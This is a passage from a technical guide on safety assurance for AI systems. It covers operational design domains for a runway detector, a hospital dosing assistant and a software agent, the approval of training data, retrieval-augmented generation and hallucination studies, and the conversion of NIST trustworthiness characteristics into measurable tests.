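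To specify exclusions, Werner and colleagues adapt the table format of ISO 34503. Each row gives an attribute, its value and unit, and whether the domain includes or excludes that value. If a condition matches an excluded row, the system must stay off or be switched off. For the AI component, they add one column for how often each value should occur in the data and another for the sensor that supplies it. Frequency matters because a model trained mostly on approaches at 1 km may do poorly at 5 km, even though the domain includes both distances.

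Engineers can check their data against a written domain, and may find that much of it falls outside. Dario and colleagues compared the position and attitude recorded for each training image in LARD, a public collection of runway pictures, with the landing cone. Of the set's 12,212 synthetic images, generated with Google Earth Studio, only 7,868 (64%) were inside the cone.

The share that meets the full domain could be lower still, because the check covered only the cone and the images carry no information about weather or lighting. Including the 4,344 images outside the cone in LARD was not necessarily an error, since extra images can help training. But counting all 12,212 images as evidence about this domain would overstate the amount of evidence by more than half. Dario and colleagues removed the 4,344 images before training their detector.

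### When conditions interact

Specifying a separate range for each parameter implies that every combination of values within those ranges is acceptable. Werner and colleagues state this explicitly for their format, in which each included value applies together with all the other included values. Their table for PYCASX includes altitudes up to 66,000 feet and horizontal airspeeds from zero to 600 knots, so it includes an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with no forward speed, which could not stay in the air. Including an impossible combination does little harm beyond wasting some tests.

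Combinations that are possible but dangerous matter more. Suppose the runway detector's domain requires visibility of at least 3 km and allows distances of up to 5.6 km. An aircraft 5 km away in 3 km visibility meets both requirements, but its camera cannot see the runway. Testers could miss this if they varied one parameter at a time, because the detector would perform well both in poor visibility close to the runway and at long distances in clear air.

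The remedy is to write the relation between parameters into the domain, for instance "the distance is no more than half the reported visibility". EASA asks for this where appropriate, noting that the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Some relations follow from simple geometry or physics, but others are much harder to foresee, such as the effect of a low sun on a wet runway when the aircraft is banking. Engineers can ask pilots about such cases, but may also need recorded flights to discover them.

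### The Thai clinics and unlisted conditions

An attribute missing from the table is harder to catch than a missing relation. The format that Werner and colleagues use treats an unlisted attribute as having no effect on the system, and engineers have to validate that assumption. For example, the runway detector's domain does not mention the colour of the surrounding land. That omission could be reasonable, but the training images inside the cone show only 27 runways.

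A field study in Thailand shows what happens when such assumptions fail. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a Google system to check photographs of the retina. The system graded an image in minutes, where clinics had previously waited weeks for a specialist. To avoid wrong grades, it rejected any photograph below a set quality. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of the 1,838 images nurses put through it, or 21%.

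Poor lighting was a major cause. The camera needs a wide pupil to take a clear picture of the retina, and pupils widen in the dark. Only two of the 11 clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. At the others, nurses photographed patients in ordinary rooms, sometimes with other activities nearby. Human graders had often managed with such pictures, so the nurses previously had little reason to treat the lighting as a serious problem.

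The clinics had to upload each image for analysis, so slow internet connections delayed screening, though they did not cause rejections. At one clinic a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened from about 200 to about 100.

The rejection rate also understates the share of patients affected, since most people have two eyes to photograph. If each patient supplied one image per eye, a 21% rejection rate would affect between 21% and 42% of patients, depending on how often both images were rejected. The procedure sent people with rejected images to a specialist, which could mean a long trip for someone with healthy eyes.

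The software rejected poor images, as its designers intended, because rejecting an image is safer than guessing. But the project lacked an operating domain that covered room lighting and the internet connection. Specifying a maximum light level and a maximum image upload time would have let the team check each clinic before installing anything. The team could then have supplied blinds, used drops to widen pupils, or chosen other clinics. The observations date from 2018 and 2019, so the 21% does not describe current products.

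### Deriving a domain from recorded data

Records of past operation may contain relations and conditions that experts did not think of. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose a way to build the whole domain from such records. They treat each recorded condition as a point, with one coordinate per parameter, and count a new condition as inside the domain if it is close enough to the recorded points.

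Their measure of closeness is the *affinity*, a number from 0 to 1. For a single recorded point *i*, in the version they use, it is

α*ᵢ* = exp(−½ [(*d*₁/*w*₁)² + (*d*₂/*w*₂)² + … + (*d*ₙ/*w*ₙ)²])

where each *d* is the difference between the new condition and the recorded point in one parameter, and each *w* is a width that controls how quickly affinity falls with distance. The method sets the widths from the gaps between neighbouring points. Points with close neighbours get wider influence, and isolated points get less. The affinities for all *N* recorded points then combine as

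α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α*ₙ*), with one factor for each of the *N* points.

Suppose a new condition lies one width away from each of two recorded points. Its affinity to each is exp(−½), or about 0.61, and its combined affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. At three widths from both points, the combined affinity would be about 0.02.

A condition is inside the domain if its affinity is at least a threshold, ζ. To choose ζ, engineers set aside records of conditions they know to be inside and decide what share of such conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake. With 99 records and a limit of 10%, ζ is the tenth-lowest affinity among them. The next condition that is truly inside then has at most a 10% chance of falling below ζ, provided that it comes from the same source as the records. This guarantee does not limit the more dangerous error of counting an unsafe condition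 as inside.

Engineers can address part of that danger by listing known examples that must be excluded. The method checks the affinity at each listed example against a second, lower limit. Where the affinity is too high, the method narrows the influence of the recorded point that contributes most, and repeats this until every listed example is under the limit. This step does not address unsafe conditions that are missing from the list.

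#### Test results

The first tests used invented domains whose true boundaries were known. Christensen and colleagues compared their method with the *convex hull*, the shape a tight elastic sheet would make around the recorded points. Each score was the area shared by the estimated and true domains, divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. For a domain made of two separate discs, their method scored 0.86 and the hull 0.49, because the hull fills in the gap between the discs. For a banana-shaped domain, the scores were 0.78 and 0.34.

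However, the hull is a weak baseline, and several established statistical methods ranked points slightly better than the new method on these two-dimensional shapes. Christensen and colleagues claim other advantages for their method, such as producing the same domain regardless of the order of the records, which helps when a regulator wants to reproduce a result. With five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain, which shows how much its accuracy depends on calibrating the threshold.

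A more realistic test used simulated versions of two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one advising on vertical manoeuvres and the other on horizontal ones. The researchers had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and they already knew each system's correct domain. More than 99% of the conditions that the method classified as inside a domain were inside it. But at the calibrated thresholds, it identified only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recorded states did not cover large parts of either domain.

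In another test, the researchers excluded a region in which two aircraft are within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. Separate ranges for each variable miss this region because neither value is a reason for exclusion on its own. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of new points from that region. The affinity method accepted 4.2%, and adding known outside points reduced this to 0.55%.

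#### Comparison with expert-written domains

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If pilots often flew unsafe approaches, the derived domain would include them. They also have not tested how the method performs when conditions change between development and use, or when records are mislabelled.

The LARD images show the danger of deriving a domain from data alone. If engineers had assumed that all 12,212 images lay inside the detector's domain, the 4,344 outside the landing cone would have helped to define it. The derived domain would have fitted the data closely and hidden the mismatch that the expert-written domain revealed. Werner and colleagues, four of whom developed the affinity method, warn against this approach because existing data may not represent the conditions of use. They recommend using datasets to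 find attributes that experts have missed.

Experts can also exclude a condition that is absent from the records, such as a volcanic ash cloud, and explain the reason to a pilot. But they can miss combinations, because nobody can think through every pairing of a dozen parameters. It therefore makes sense to have experts define the domain first, then derive a second one from the records and investigate where the two differ. If only the experts include a condition, the team lacks data on it and should collect some or narrow the domain. If only the data include it, somebody with operational knowledge has to decide whether the experts overlooked a legitimate use or the records contain something that should not happen.

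### A domain for the dosing assistant

Engineers have begun to apply the ODD to systems that do not move. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* uses it in a method for showing that high-risk systems comply with the EU AI Act. The parameters for the invented dosing assistant might look like this.

| Parameter | Inside | Outside | What observes it |
|---|---|---|---|
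| Question type | Dose, frequency or maximum dose of one named drug | Everything else | Software that classifies the question |
| Patient group | Adults aged 18 or over, not pregnant | Everyone else | Required fields that the nurse fills in |
| Language | English | Other languages and mixtures | Language-detection software |
| Documents | Adult chapters of the current drug guide | Older editions and pasted text | The version number of the retrieved page |
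| Users | Trained staff on general wards | Everyone else | Login and workstation records |

This domain, too, needs to specify relations between conditions, because otherwise a question could satisfy all five rows and still lack the fact that determines the answer. If the guide adjusts a drug's dose for poor kidney function, a question about that drug is inside the domain only when the nurse has supplied a recent kidney test. If the guide doses a drug by weight, the question needs to include the patient's weight.

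The observers in the last column vary in reliability. Login records and version numbers are reliable because computers already keep them for other purposes, but the nurse may mistype an age. The software that classifies questions is probably another trained model, with its own error rate and operating domain.

Language is harder to bound than sensor readings. An approach angle of 3.1° lies between 3.0° and 3.2°, and the runway looks much the same from all three, so engineers can infer something about nearby angles from a test at one. Questions have no comparable scale. "Is 50 mg safe?" and "Is 50 mg safe by injection?" differ by two words but can have opposite answers. Software can convert sentences to numbers and place similar ones near each other, so engineers could calculate affinities for them, but similarly worded questions may still have different answers. Christensen and colleagues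 designed their method for continuous parameters and tested it on numerical data, not text.

Missing information is also harder to notice in language. An altimeter reports the aircraft's height automatically, but a nurse can forget to mention that a patient is pregnant and still type a question that looks complete. Meaning can also depend on earlier messages. "And for the patient in the next bed?" is impossible to classify without them, and it may change the patient group partway through the conversation.

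The hospital can reduce these problems with a form that requires the drug, age, weight and route before the assistant accepts a question. A form is somewhat less convenient than free text, but it turns several vague conditions into values that software can check. The hospital should also list the few question types that are inside the operating domain and treat everything else as outside, as the table does, because nobody can list every unsuitable question in advance.

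The hospital can test the wording of the domain before it tests the assistant. For example, two pharmacists could independently sort 200 real questions into those inside the domain and those outside it. If they disagree about 30 of them, the definition is too vague for software to apply, and the hospital should rewrite it to make clear where those questions belong.

### A domain for a software agent

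A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. As another illustration, suppose the hospital uses one to enter changes in its drug guide after pharmacists approve them.

| Parameter | Inside | Outside | What observes or enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Entering one approved change | Choosing a dose or making an unapproved change | The pharmacy's approval record |
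| Tools | Guide search and text editor | Web browser, email and command line | The program that runs the agent |
| Permissions | Reading the guide and editing a draft | Editing the published guide or reading patient records | Access rights on the agent's account |
| Extent | One drug's page, for up to 15 minutes | Other pages or longer sessions | The editor's file list and a clock |

An agent's tools and permissions are easier to limit than the questions it is asked. If its account has no right to edit the published guide, a correctly configured computer blocks the attempt whatever text the model produces. But the wording of an approved task can still be ambiguous. An instruction to "correct the maximum dose throughout" might or might not include the section on children, and an agent with permission to edit the whole guide could change that section either way. The approval record should therefore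 name the exact entry, the old value and the new one.

Permissions can interact in the same way as distance and visibility. An agent that can both read patient records and send email outside the hospital can leak those records by email, while an agent with only one of these permissions cannot. This risk exists even if the hospital approved each permission separately. The domain specification should therefore list which combinations of permissions are acceptable, and the hospital should review the full set whenever it adds a tool.

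An agent also changes the conditions in which it works. Each edit to the draft guide alters the page the agent works from next, whereas filming a runway leaves the runway unchanged. If the agent deletes the heading that separates adult from children's doses, its next edit may land in the wrong section, even though the task was inside the domain when it began. The hospital therefore has to apply the limits before each action, not only at the start.

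## Choosing approved data and tying answers to it

Engineers can tell from a written operating domain what kinds of data they need, but somebody still has to decide which data are good enough to use. *Approved data* are data or documents that a named authority has checked and released for a stated use, under version control. The runway detector needs approved images for training and testing. The dosing assistant needs approved test questions and also *grounding*, which means making a model's answer depend on approved documents and letting staff check it against them. A hospital can ground the assistant in an excellent drug guide and still test it badly, for example with questions whose answers are out of date.

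### Approving training and test data

Before releasing a dataset for the runway detector, the approver should check six properties.

| Property | Question for the approver | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the examples fall inside the operating domain? | The test set includes steeper approaches than the aircraft will fly |
| Coverage | Does every part of the domain have enough examples? | All the images near the 3-nautical-mile limit come from one airport |
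| Label quality | Are the recorded answers right? | An annotator outlined a taxiway |
| Provenance | Where did each example come from, and who has changed it? | Nobody knows which images are synthetic |
| Independence | Did developers keep the test set out of training? | Frames from one landing appear in both sets |
| Version control | Can the team recover the exact data behind a result? | Somebody corrected the labels and overwrote the old file |

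Wrong labels limit what a test can show. Suppose 1% of the labels in a test set of 10,000 images are wrong. A perfect detector's output would differ from 100 of the labels, giving it an apparent error rate of 1%, so the test could not confirm that it meets a required error rate of 0.1%. Engineers can re-examine every image where the detector's output and the label differ, but they will still miss images where both are wrong in the same way.

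Labels for text are harder to get right because experts disagree about them. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), a large evaluation of medical question answering, two medical annotators independently judged a sample of the material. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.76 for whether a passage supported a required statement, but only 0.51 for whether a statement was factually correct. The hospital should therefore have two pharmacists answer each test question separately. If they disagree, the guide itself may be ambiguous.

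Putting each image in only one set is not enough to keep the test set independent. The LARD images inside the landing cone show just 27 runways. If engineers divided those images at random, practically every runway would appear in both sets, and the detector could score well by recognising familiar surroundings. Assigning each runway's images to a single set prevents this, but leaves few runways for the test.

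Language models have a similar problem, because suppliers train them on large collections of public text that may include published test questions. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends non-public or newly built test cases. The hospital can write its own questions and keep them private.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues also propose that every safety statement a language model drafts for a medical device have a record of its supporting evidence, assumptions, checks, review status and changes. They have not yet tested this, but a similar record would suit a dataset. The team can add a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. For the dosing assistant, the record also needs to include the edition of the drug guide from which pharmacists took the test answers.

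### Confabulation and retrieval

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, without checking whether the text is true. NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, uses the term *confabulation* for false content that a system presents confidently. According to the profile, a system can also confabulate the reasoning or citations that appear to support an answer. Most researchers use the term "hallucination" instead, and they define it in different ways.

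Without access to the drug guide, the dosing assistant would answer from what its model learned in training, which could include other hospitals' guides and withdrawn doses. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review, cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 reached 84% accuracy on drug dosage recommendations. Newer models probably do better, but no model can have learned a dose that the hospital's pharmacists changed last week.

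The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best-matching passages along with the question. For safety-critical use, the full sequence has seven steps:

1. Pharmacists approve and date the documents.
2. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes them.
3. Software retrieves the passages that best match the question.
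4. A check determines whether those passages are sufficient to answer it.
5. The model writes an answer and cites a passage for each claim.
6. Another check compares each claim with its passage.
7. If support is missing, the assistant gives no answer and passes the question to a pharmacist.

The standard design that Kim and colleagues describe covers document selection, indexing, retrieval and generation, but not the checks in steps 4 and 6.

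#### Approving and dating the documents

If an approved document is wrong, the model may well repeat the error. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this with 1,294 questions on six subjects, including 249 on drug doses from UpToDate, a reference website for clinicians. They altered the answer in each source document, multiplying doses by factors from 0.1 to 10, and gave six models the question with the altered document. Across all subjects, when GPT-4o had answered correctly without the document, it adopted the document's wrong value 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus.

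The models adopted small errors from documents more often than absurd ones. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when the document listed 45 mg, but answered 20 mg again when the document listed 300 mg. A subtle alteration is more dangerous than an extra zero because the model is more likely to repeat it and staff are less likely to notice it.

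A model that ignored documents would be no safer. When the document was right and its own answer was wrong, GPT-4o used the document 90% of the time, which is what the hospital wants. The hospital therefore has to keep wrong guides out of the index. Pharmacists should sign off each edition, and the indexing software should reject any file whose hash differs from the approved version's. This keeps out files altered after approval, but not errors the pharmacists missed.

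To detect outdated documents, the hospital can keep a short list of doses that changed between editions and ask the assistant about those first. A changed document also needs new approval and testing. Conflicts between documents are easier to settle in advance. If the guide and a ward protocol give different maximum doses, pharmacists should decide which applies before either goes into the index, since the model has no authority to choose.

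#### Splitting and indexing

Software often splits documents by length, for instance into passages of 1,000 characters that overlap by 200. A cut in the wrong place can separate a dose from the heading "Adults" or from the instruction to halve it in kidney disease. An answer based on that passage then matches the guide's wording but omits the condition. Splitting the guide between drug entries avoids most of these errors, as long as every passage keeps its drug name, patient group, route and edition.

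Most systems then convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings are close together. This helps when a nurse uses a different word from the guide, but it can also group passages about two drugs with similar names, or about the adult and child doses of one drug.

#### Retrieving the passages

Kim and colleagues retrieved 16 passages for each of 200 medical questions from a collection that included research abstracts, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage at all. GPT-4o's answers cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones.

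A hospital with a short list of approved drugs can look up each drug by its code instead of searching by similarity. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used this method to retrieve official package inserts from a database of 583 entries. If a code had no match, the system flagged the drug for a pharmacist. They ran Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. Without the inserts, its output for 42 prescriptions (19.7%) contained a statement that contradicted the insert or clinical guidance, compared with 10 (4.7%) when it had the inserts.

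All the drugs in that test were in the database, so the study did not show how well the fallback works. The model made the ten remaining errors even though it had the right insert in its input.

Earlier conversation can cause a system to retrieve the wrong passages, even when the documents are sound. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, grounded gpt-5-mini in a single heart disease guideline and asked it the same question 100 times, about drugs after bypass surgery. Unsupported statements appeared in 5% of the answers when there was no earlier conversation and in 40% after ten earlier questions and answers. The earlier topics had influenced the search, which returned passages about patients who had received stents, not bypass surgery.

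The experiment used one question and an automated judge, so 40% is not a general error rate. The judge compared answers only with the retrieved passages, so it may have marked some statements as unsupported even though other parts of the guideline supported them. Still, the result shows that a test of single questions can miss a serious fault. Jung and colleagues suggest searching with the latest question alone. That would fail on a follow-up such as "And for the patient in the next bed?", so the dosing assistant should build its search from the nurse's completed form.

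#### Checking that the passages are sufficient

A passage can be about the right drug and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from it. A page with the adult dose of an antibiotic is insufficient for a question about a newborn's dose. The definition does not require the passages to be true, so an altered guide would meet it.

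Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult general-knowledge questions by hand and compared five models. The table gives results for three of them.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Abstained, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |

Adding passages can also make a model abstain less often. In another comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and on 52% with it. Some of that drop is useful because the passages contained the answers to some questions, but the high error rates in the third column show that models also answer when the passages don't support an answer.

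A separate model can do the checking. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, classified 93% of the 115 cases correctly. For the dosing assistant, fixed rules could do some of these checks more reliably, such as detecting that the nurse has left out a weight that the dose depends on.

#### Generating the answer and checking each claim

Longer answers contain more claims, so they have more chances for error. The answers that Kim and colleagues studied averaged about 20 statements. If each statement has a 97% chance of being right, and errors are independent, all 20 are right only 54% of the time. In the study, errors clustered somewhat. GPT-4o with retrieval gave entirely factual answers to about 62% of the questions, even though well over 90% of its statements were correct. A dosing answer should therefore be a line or two long.

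Software can check a claim by comparing the drug, number, unit and route in the answer with those in the cited passage. This catches a wrong figure but not a missing condition, such as "only if kidney function is normal". A second language model may catch the omission, but it may make the same mistake if it resembles the first. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), who tested chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency, advise organisations in *Measuring What Matters* to compare any automated evaluator with human judgements. In the hospital, pharmacists could mark a few hundred answers and count the errors that the software missed.

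Alternatively, the model can choose the entry and then display the guide's text verbatim. This removes paraphrasing errors, although the model can still choose the wrong entry.

#### Abstaining

The last step fails when the documents don't cover a question but the model answers anyway. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers to patients who were about to consent to a procedure. They found hallucinations in 5 of 52 answers with retrieval and 15 of 39 without it. For four of the five hallucinated answers with retrieval, the documents didn't answer the patient's question.

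Refusing whenever the passages are insufficient blocks some correct answers, because models sometimes answer correctly without support. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and set a threshold below which the system gives no answer. For some models and datasets, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. A company answering trivia questions might prefer that compromise, but the hospital should not, since a nurse cannot check an unsupported dose against the guide.

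### Why a cited answer can still be wrong

Lawyers also need answers they can trace to an authoritative document, and companies have sold them retrieval-based tools since 2023. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that kind of claim on three commercial products and on GPT-4 without access to documents in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before the test and graded the answers by hand.

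The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on roughly one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, supported answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw to 42% and Ask Practical Law AI to about 20%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to 62%, which partly explains its low hallucination rate.

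Most of the wrong answers Magesh and colleagues describe cite real documents. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. Both links worked, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a nurse in the hospital could see a link to the right drug's page and miss that the dose comes from the section on another condition.

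The causes differed between products, and one answer could have several. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Errors in reasoning from the retrieved text contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than better reasoning would, and the reverse was true for Westlaw.

Magesh and colleagues also suspected that Westlaw's software added citations after the model wrote its answer and omitted citations to cases marked as overruled. Some statements based on overruled cases therefore had no citation, which made the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check. When an assistant removes a citation, it should also remove any claim left unsupported.

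The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, and the products have changed since the tests in spring 2024, so the percentages do not estimate how often today's legal tools are wrong in ordinary use. The types of citation failure they found are still worth testing for.

### Which improvement helps most?

Suppose the dosing assistant retrieves the right passage for 95% of questions, and answers from the right passage are correct 98% of the time. When retrieval fails, the assistant abstains in 70% of cases and gives a wrong answer in the other 30%. These figures are invented for illustration. With *r* for the retrieval rate, *a* for accuracy given the right passage and *b* for the abstention rate after failed retrieval, the shares are:

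- right: *r* × *a* = 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%
- wrong: *r* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*) = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%
- withheld: (1 − *r*) × *b* = 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%

The hospital could halve any one of the three failure rates, or add a claim check. The check in the last row catches 80% of wrong answers but also blocks 2% of right ones.

| Change | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.10% | 3.40% | 3.50% |
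| Retrieval failures fall from 5% to 2.5% | 95.55% | 2.70% | 1.75% |
| Reading errors fall from 2% to 1% | 94.05% | 2.45% | 3.50% |
| Wrong answers after failed retrieval fall from 30% to 15% | 93.10% | 2.65% | 4.25% |
| Claim check added | 91.24% | 0.68% | 8.08% |

Better retrieval increases the number of right answers the most. Among the three halvings, halving reading errors improves safety the most, because 95% of questions reach the reading step. Even perfect retrieval would leave 2% of answers wrong. The claim check reduces wrong answers far more than any halving, because it applies to errors from both sources, but it more than doubles the number of withheld answers. Out of 200 questions a day, about 16 would go to pharmacists instead of 7.

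The hospital's earlier tolerance allowed one dangerous dose in 7,300 answers. With 3.4% of its answers wrong, the assistant would meet that tolerance only if at most one wrong answer in about 250 were dangerous. With the claim check, the limit rises to one in 50. Neither is safe to assume for a tool that states doses, so the hospital would need a better check, a narrower set of drugs, or evidence that nurses catch more errors than it had assumed.

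The best improvement also depends on the model. In the hand-labelled test by Joren and colleagues, the percentages for GPT-4o correspond to 16 wrong answers in 115, eight with sufficient passages and eight without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 21 wrong answers, 19 of them with insufficient passages. Abstaining when passages were insufficient would have removed most of Claude's errors but only half of GPT-4o's. The hospital should measure *r*, *a* and *b* separately with its own guide, because a single accuracy score would not show which one to improve.

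### Why the medical results conflict

Retrieval made answers slightly worse in the study by Kim and colleagues. For GPT-4o, the share of entirely factual answers fell by six percentage points, from 68%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, it fell by one point, from 39.5%. The study is hard to dismiss because it draws on more than 80,000 judgements by eighteen medical experts.

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared models with and without access to a German surgical guideline. It reports that hallucinated content fell from 42% to 4% with the guideline, according to an automated judge. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises earlier work in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations in answers about contrast agents for medical scans, but made two out of three models less accurate on questions about preventive antibiotics.

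The document collections probably explain much of the difference. Kim and colleagues searched a huge general collection with questions not written for it. The German benchmark took its questions from the guideline that the software searched, so the collection contained the answers. Liu and colleagues matched drugs to inserts by code. The dosing assistant resembles the last two, more favourable cases as long as nurses ask about drugs in the guide. When they ask about something else, it depends on abstention, which caused most of the errors in the consent study.

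Retrieval adds less general knowledge as models learn more medicine. In the German benchmark, it improved accuracy mainly in the weaker models. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o was better than Llama at writing correct statements while citing irrelevant passages (95% against 86%). That makes the answer safer, but readers still cannot verify a true statement from an irrelevant source. Retrieval remains useful for supplying the hospital's current dose and a page on which to check it.

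None of these experiments tested the most capable models on sale in autumn 2026. The newest results come from gpt-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, both relatively small. Larger models may misread fewer passages and abstain more reliably, but the hospital would have to test that with its own documents.

### Grounding or training on domain data?

The hospital could instead *fine-tune* a model, which means continuing its training on the guide and on examples of good answers. A fine-tuned model can learn local abbreviations and the preferred form of an answer, and it has no search step to go wrong. But it gives the nurse no passage to check. When pharmacists change a dose, the hospital has to train the model again and then show that the old dose no longer appears in its answers, whereas with retrieval the pharmacists only have to replace one entry in the guide.

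Direct evidence is limited. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 general-knowledge questions with retrieved passages. On one dataset, retrieval alone had raised correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, and fine-tuning raised them to 31.4%. On another, fine-tuning reduced them from 46.6% to 43.4%. The researchers also tried replacing a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know". On the first dataset, the models trained this way abstained on about 2% of questions or fewer, compared with 12% before fine-tuning, and gave more wrong answers. The experiment did not use medical documents, and a larger model or a different training method might produce better results. Still, it gives the hospital no reason to expect that fine-tuning will teach a model when to abstain.

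Fine-tuning is more promising for steps other than writing the answer, such as filtering the passages the system retrieves. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on their experts' relevance labels to remove irrelevant passages, and also had the system rewrite its search query. Neither change helped consistently on its own, but together they raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on one set of medical exam questions, and GPT-4o's by 3.4. GPT-4o did not improve on three easier sets, where it already scored highly.

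The hospital could do the same by having pharmacists mark which guide entries answer a sample of real questions. The model would learn only how to find the right entry, and the doses would still come from the current guide. The pharmacists' marks would be training data, so they would need the same checks for coverage, label quality and independence as the runway images.

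## Turning NIST's trustworthiness characteristics into tests

Approved data become useful evidence only when testers know what result would count as success. The seven characteristics in NIST's framework are too broad for that. Nobody can test whether the dosing assistant is "safe" without knowing which harms count and how many are too many. A team can get from a characteristic to a usable test in five steps:

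1. *Requirement*: say what the characteristic means for this system, such as "the assistant gives the dose in the current drug guide".
2. *Measure*: choose something to count, such as wrong doses per 1,000 questions.
3. *Threshold*: set the worst acceptable value and write down the reason for it.
4. *Test*: decide who will ask what, and under which conditions.
5. *Record*: keep the result with the details that somebody else would need to repeat the test.

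The team should set the threshold before it sees any results, because otherwise it can pick a value that the system already meets.

The table applies these steps to the dosing assistant. All the figures are illustrative and assume 200 questions a day.

| Characteristic | Requirement | Measure and threshold | Reason for the threshold | Test | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The assistant gives the dose in the current guide, every time | Wrong doses: at most 1 in 1,000 questions inside the domain. Needless refusals: at most 1 in 20 | Staff who look up doses themselves get 1 in 500 wrong, and pharmacists can take ten extra calls a day | Two pharmacists mark answers to real ward questions, including repeats | Results by drug and ward, model version, guide edition |
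| Safe | The remaining risk is within the hospital's tolerance | Dangerous doses: at most 1 in 7,300 questions | About one a year reaches a patient if staff catch nine in ten | Stress tests and questions outside the domain | Conditions in which the assistant failed safely, and conditions nobody tried |
| Secure and resilient | Nobody can change a dose unnoticed, and the service recovers from faults | Altered pages accepted: none in 200 attempts. Recovery time: at most 10 minutes | One altered page could affect every patient on that drug, and pharmacists can cover a short outage by phone | Security testers alter guide pages, hide instructions in pasted text and crash the server | Each attack or fault, its result and the repair |
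| Accountable and transparent | The hospital can trace every answer | Traceable answers: all 100 in a monthly sample | Any answer could be the one that an investigator needs | An auditor works back from each answer to the guide entry and the pharmacist who approved it | Gaps in the trail and who must close them |
| Explainable and interpretable | Nurses understand which patients a dose is for | Nurses who name the right patient group: at least 95% | Nurses reach 95% with the printed guide | Nurses read sample answers and explain whom each dose is for | The screens and the nurses' explanations |
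| Privacy-enhanced | The logs do not reveal who a patient is | Patients who share any logged set of details: at least 10 | Ward staff could guess the patient's identity in a smaller group | An analyst outside the project tries to identify patients | What the log contains, who can read it and for how long |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The assistant serves all staff equally well | Gap in needless refusals between native and other English speakers: at most 2 percentage points | A wider gap would push some nurses towards unapproved sources | Both groups ask about the same cases in their own words | Results for each group |

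The first row needs a limit on refusals as well as on wrong doses, because an assistant that refused every question would never state a wrong dose. The assistant with a claim check in the earlier worked example would exceed both limits, because it got 0.68% of questions wrong and withheld 8.08% of answers.

A team may reasonably put little effort into characteristics that hardly matter for its system, such as privacy for a camera that films runways. NIST's *Measure* playbook page asks organisations to document any characteristic they will not measure and justify the omission. It also suggests testing teams separate from the developers, since developers tend to test for problems they have already thought of.

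### Testing in conditions like the ward

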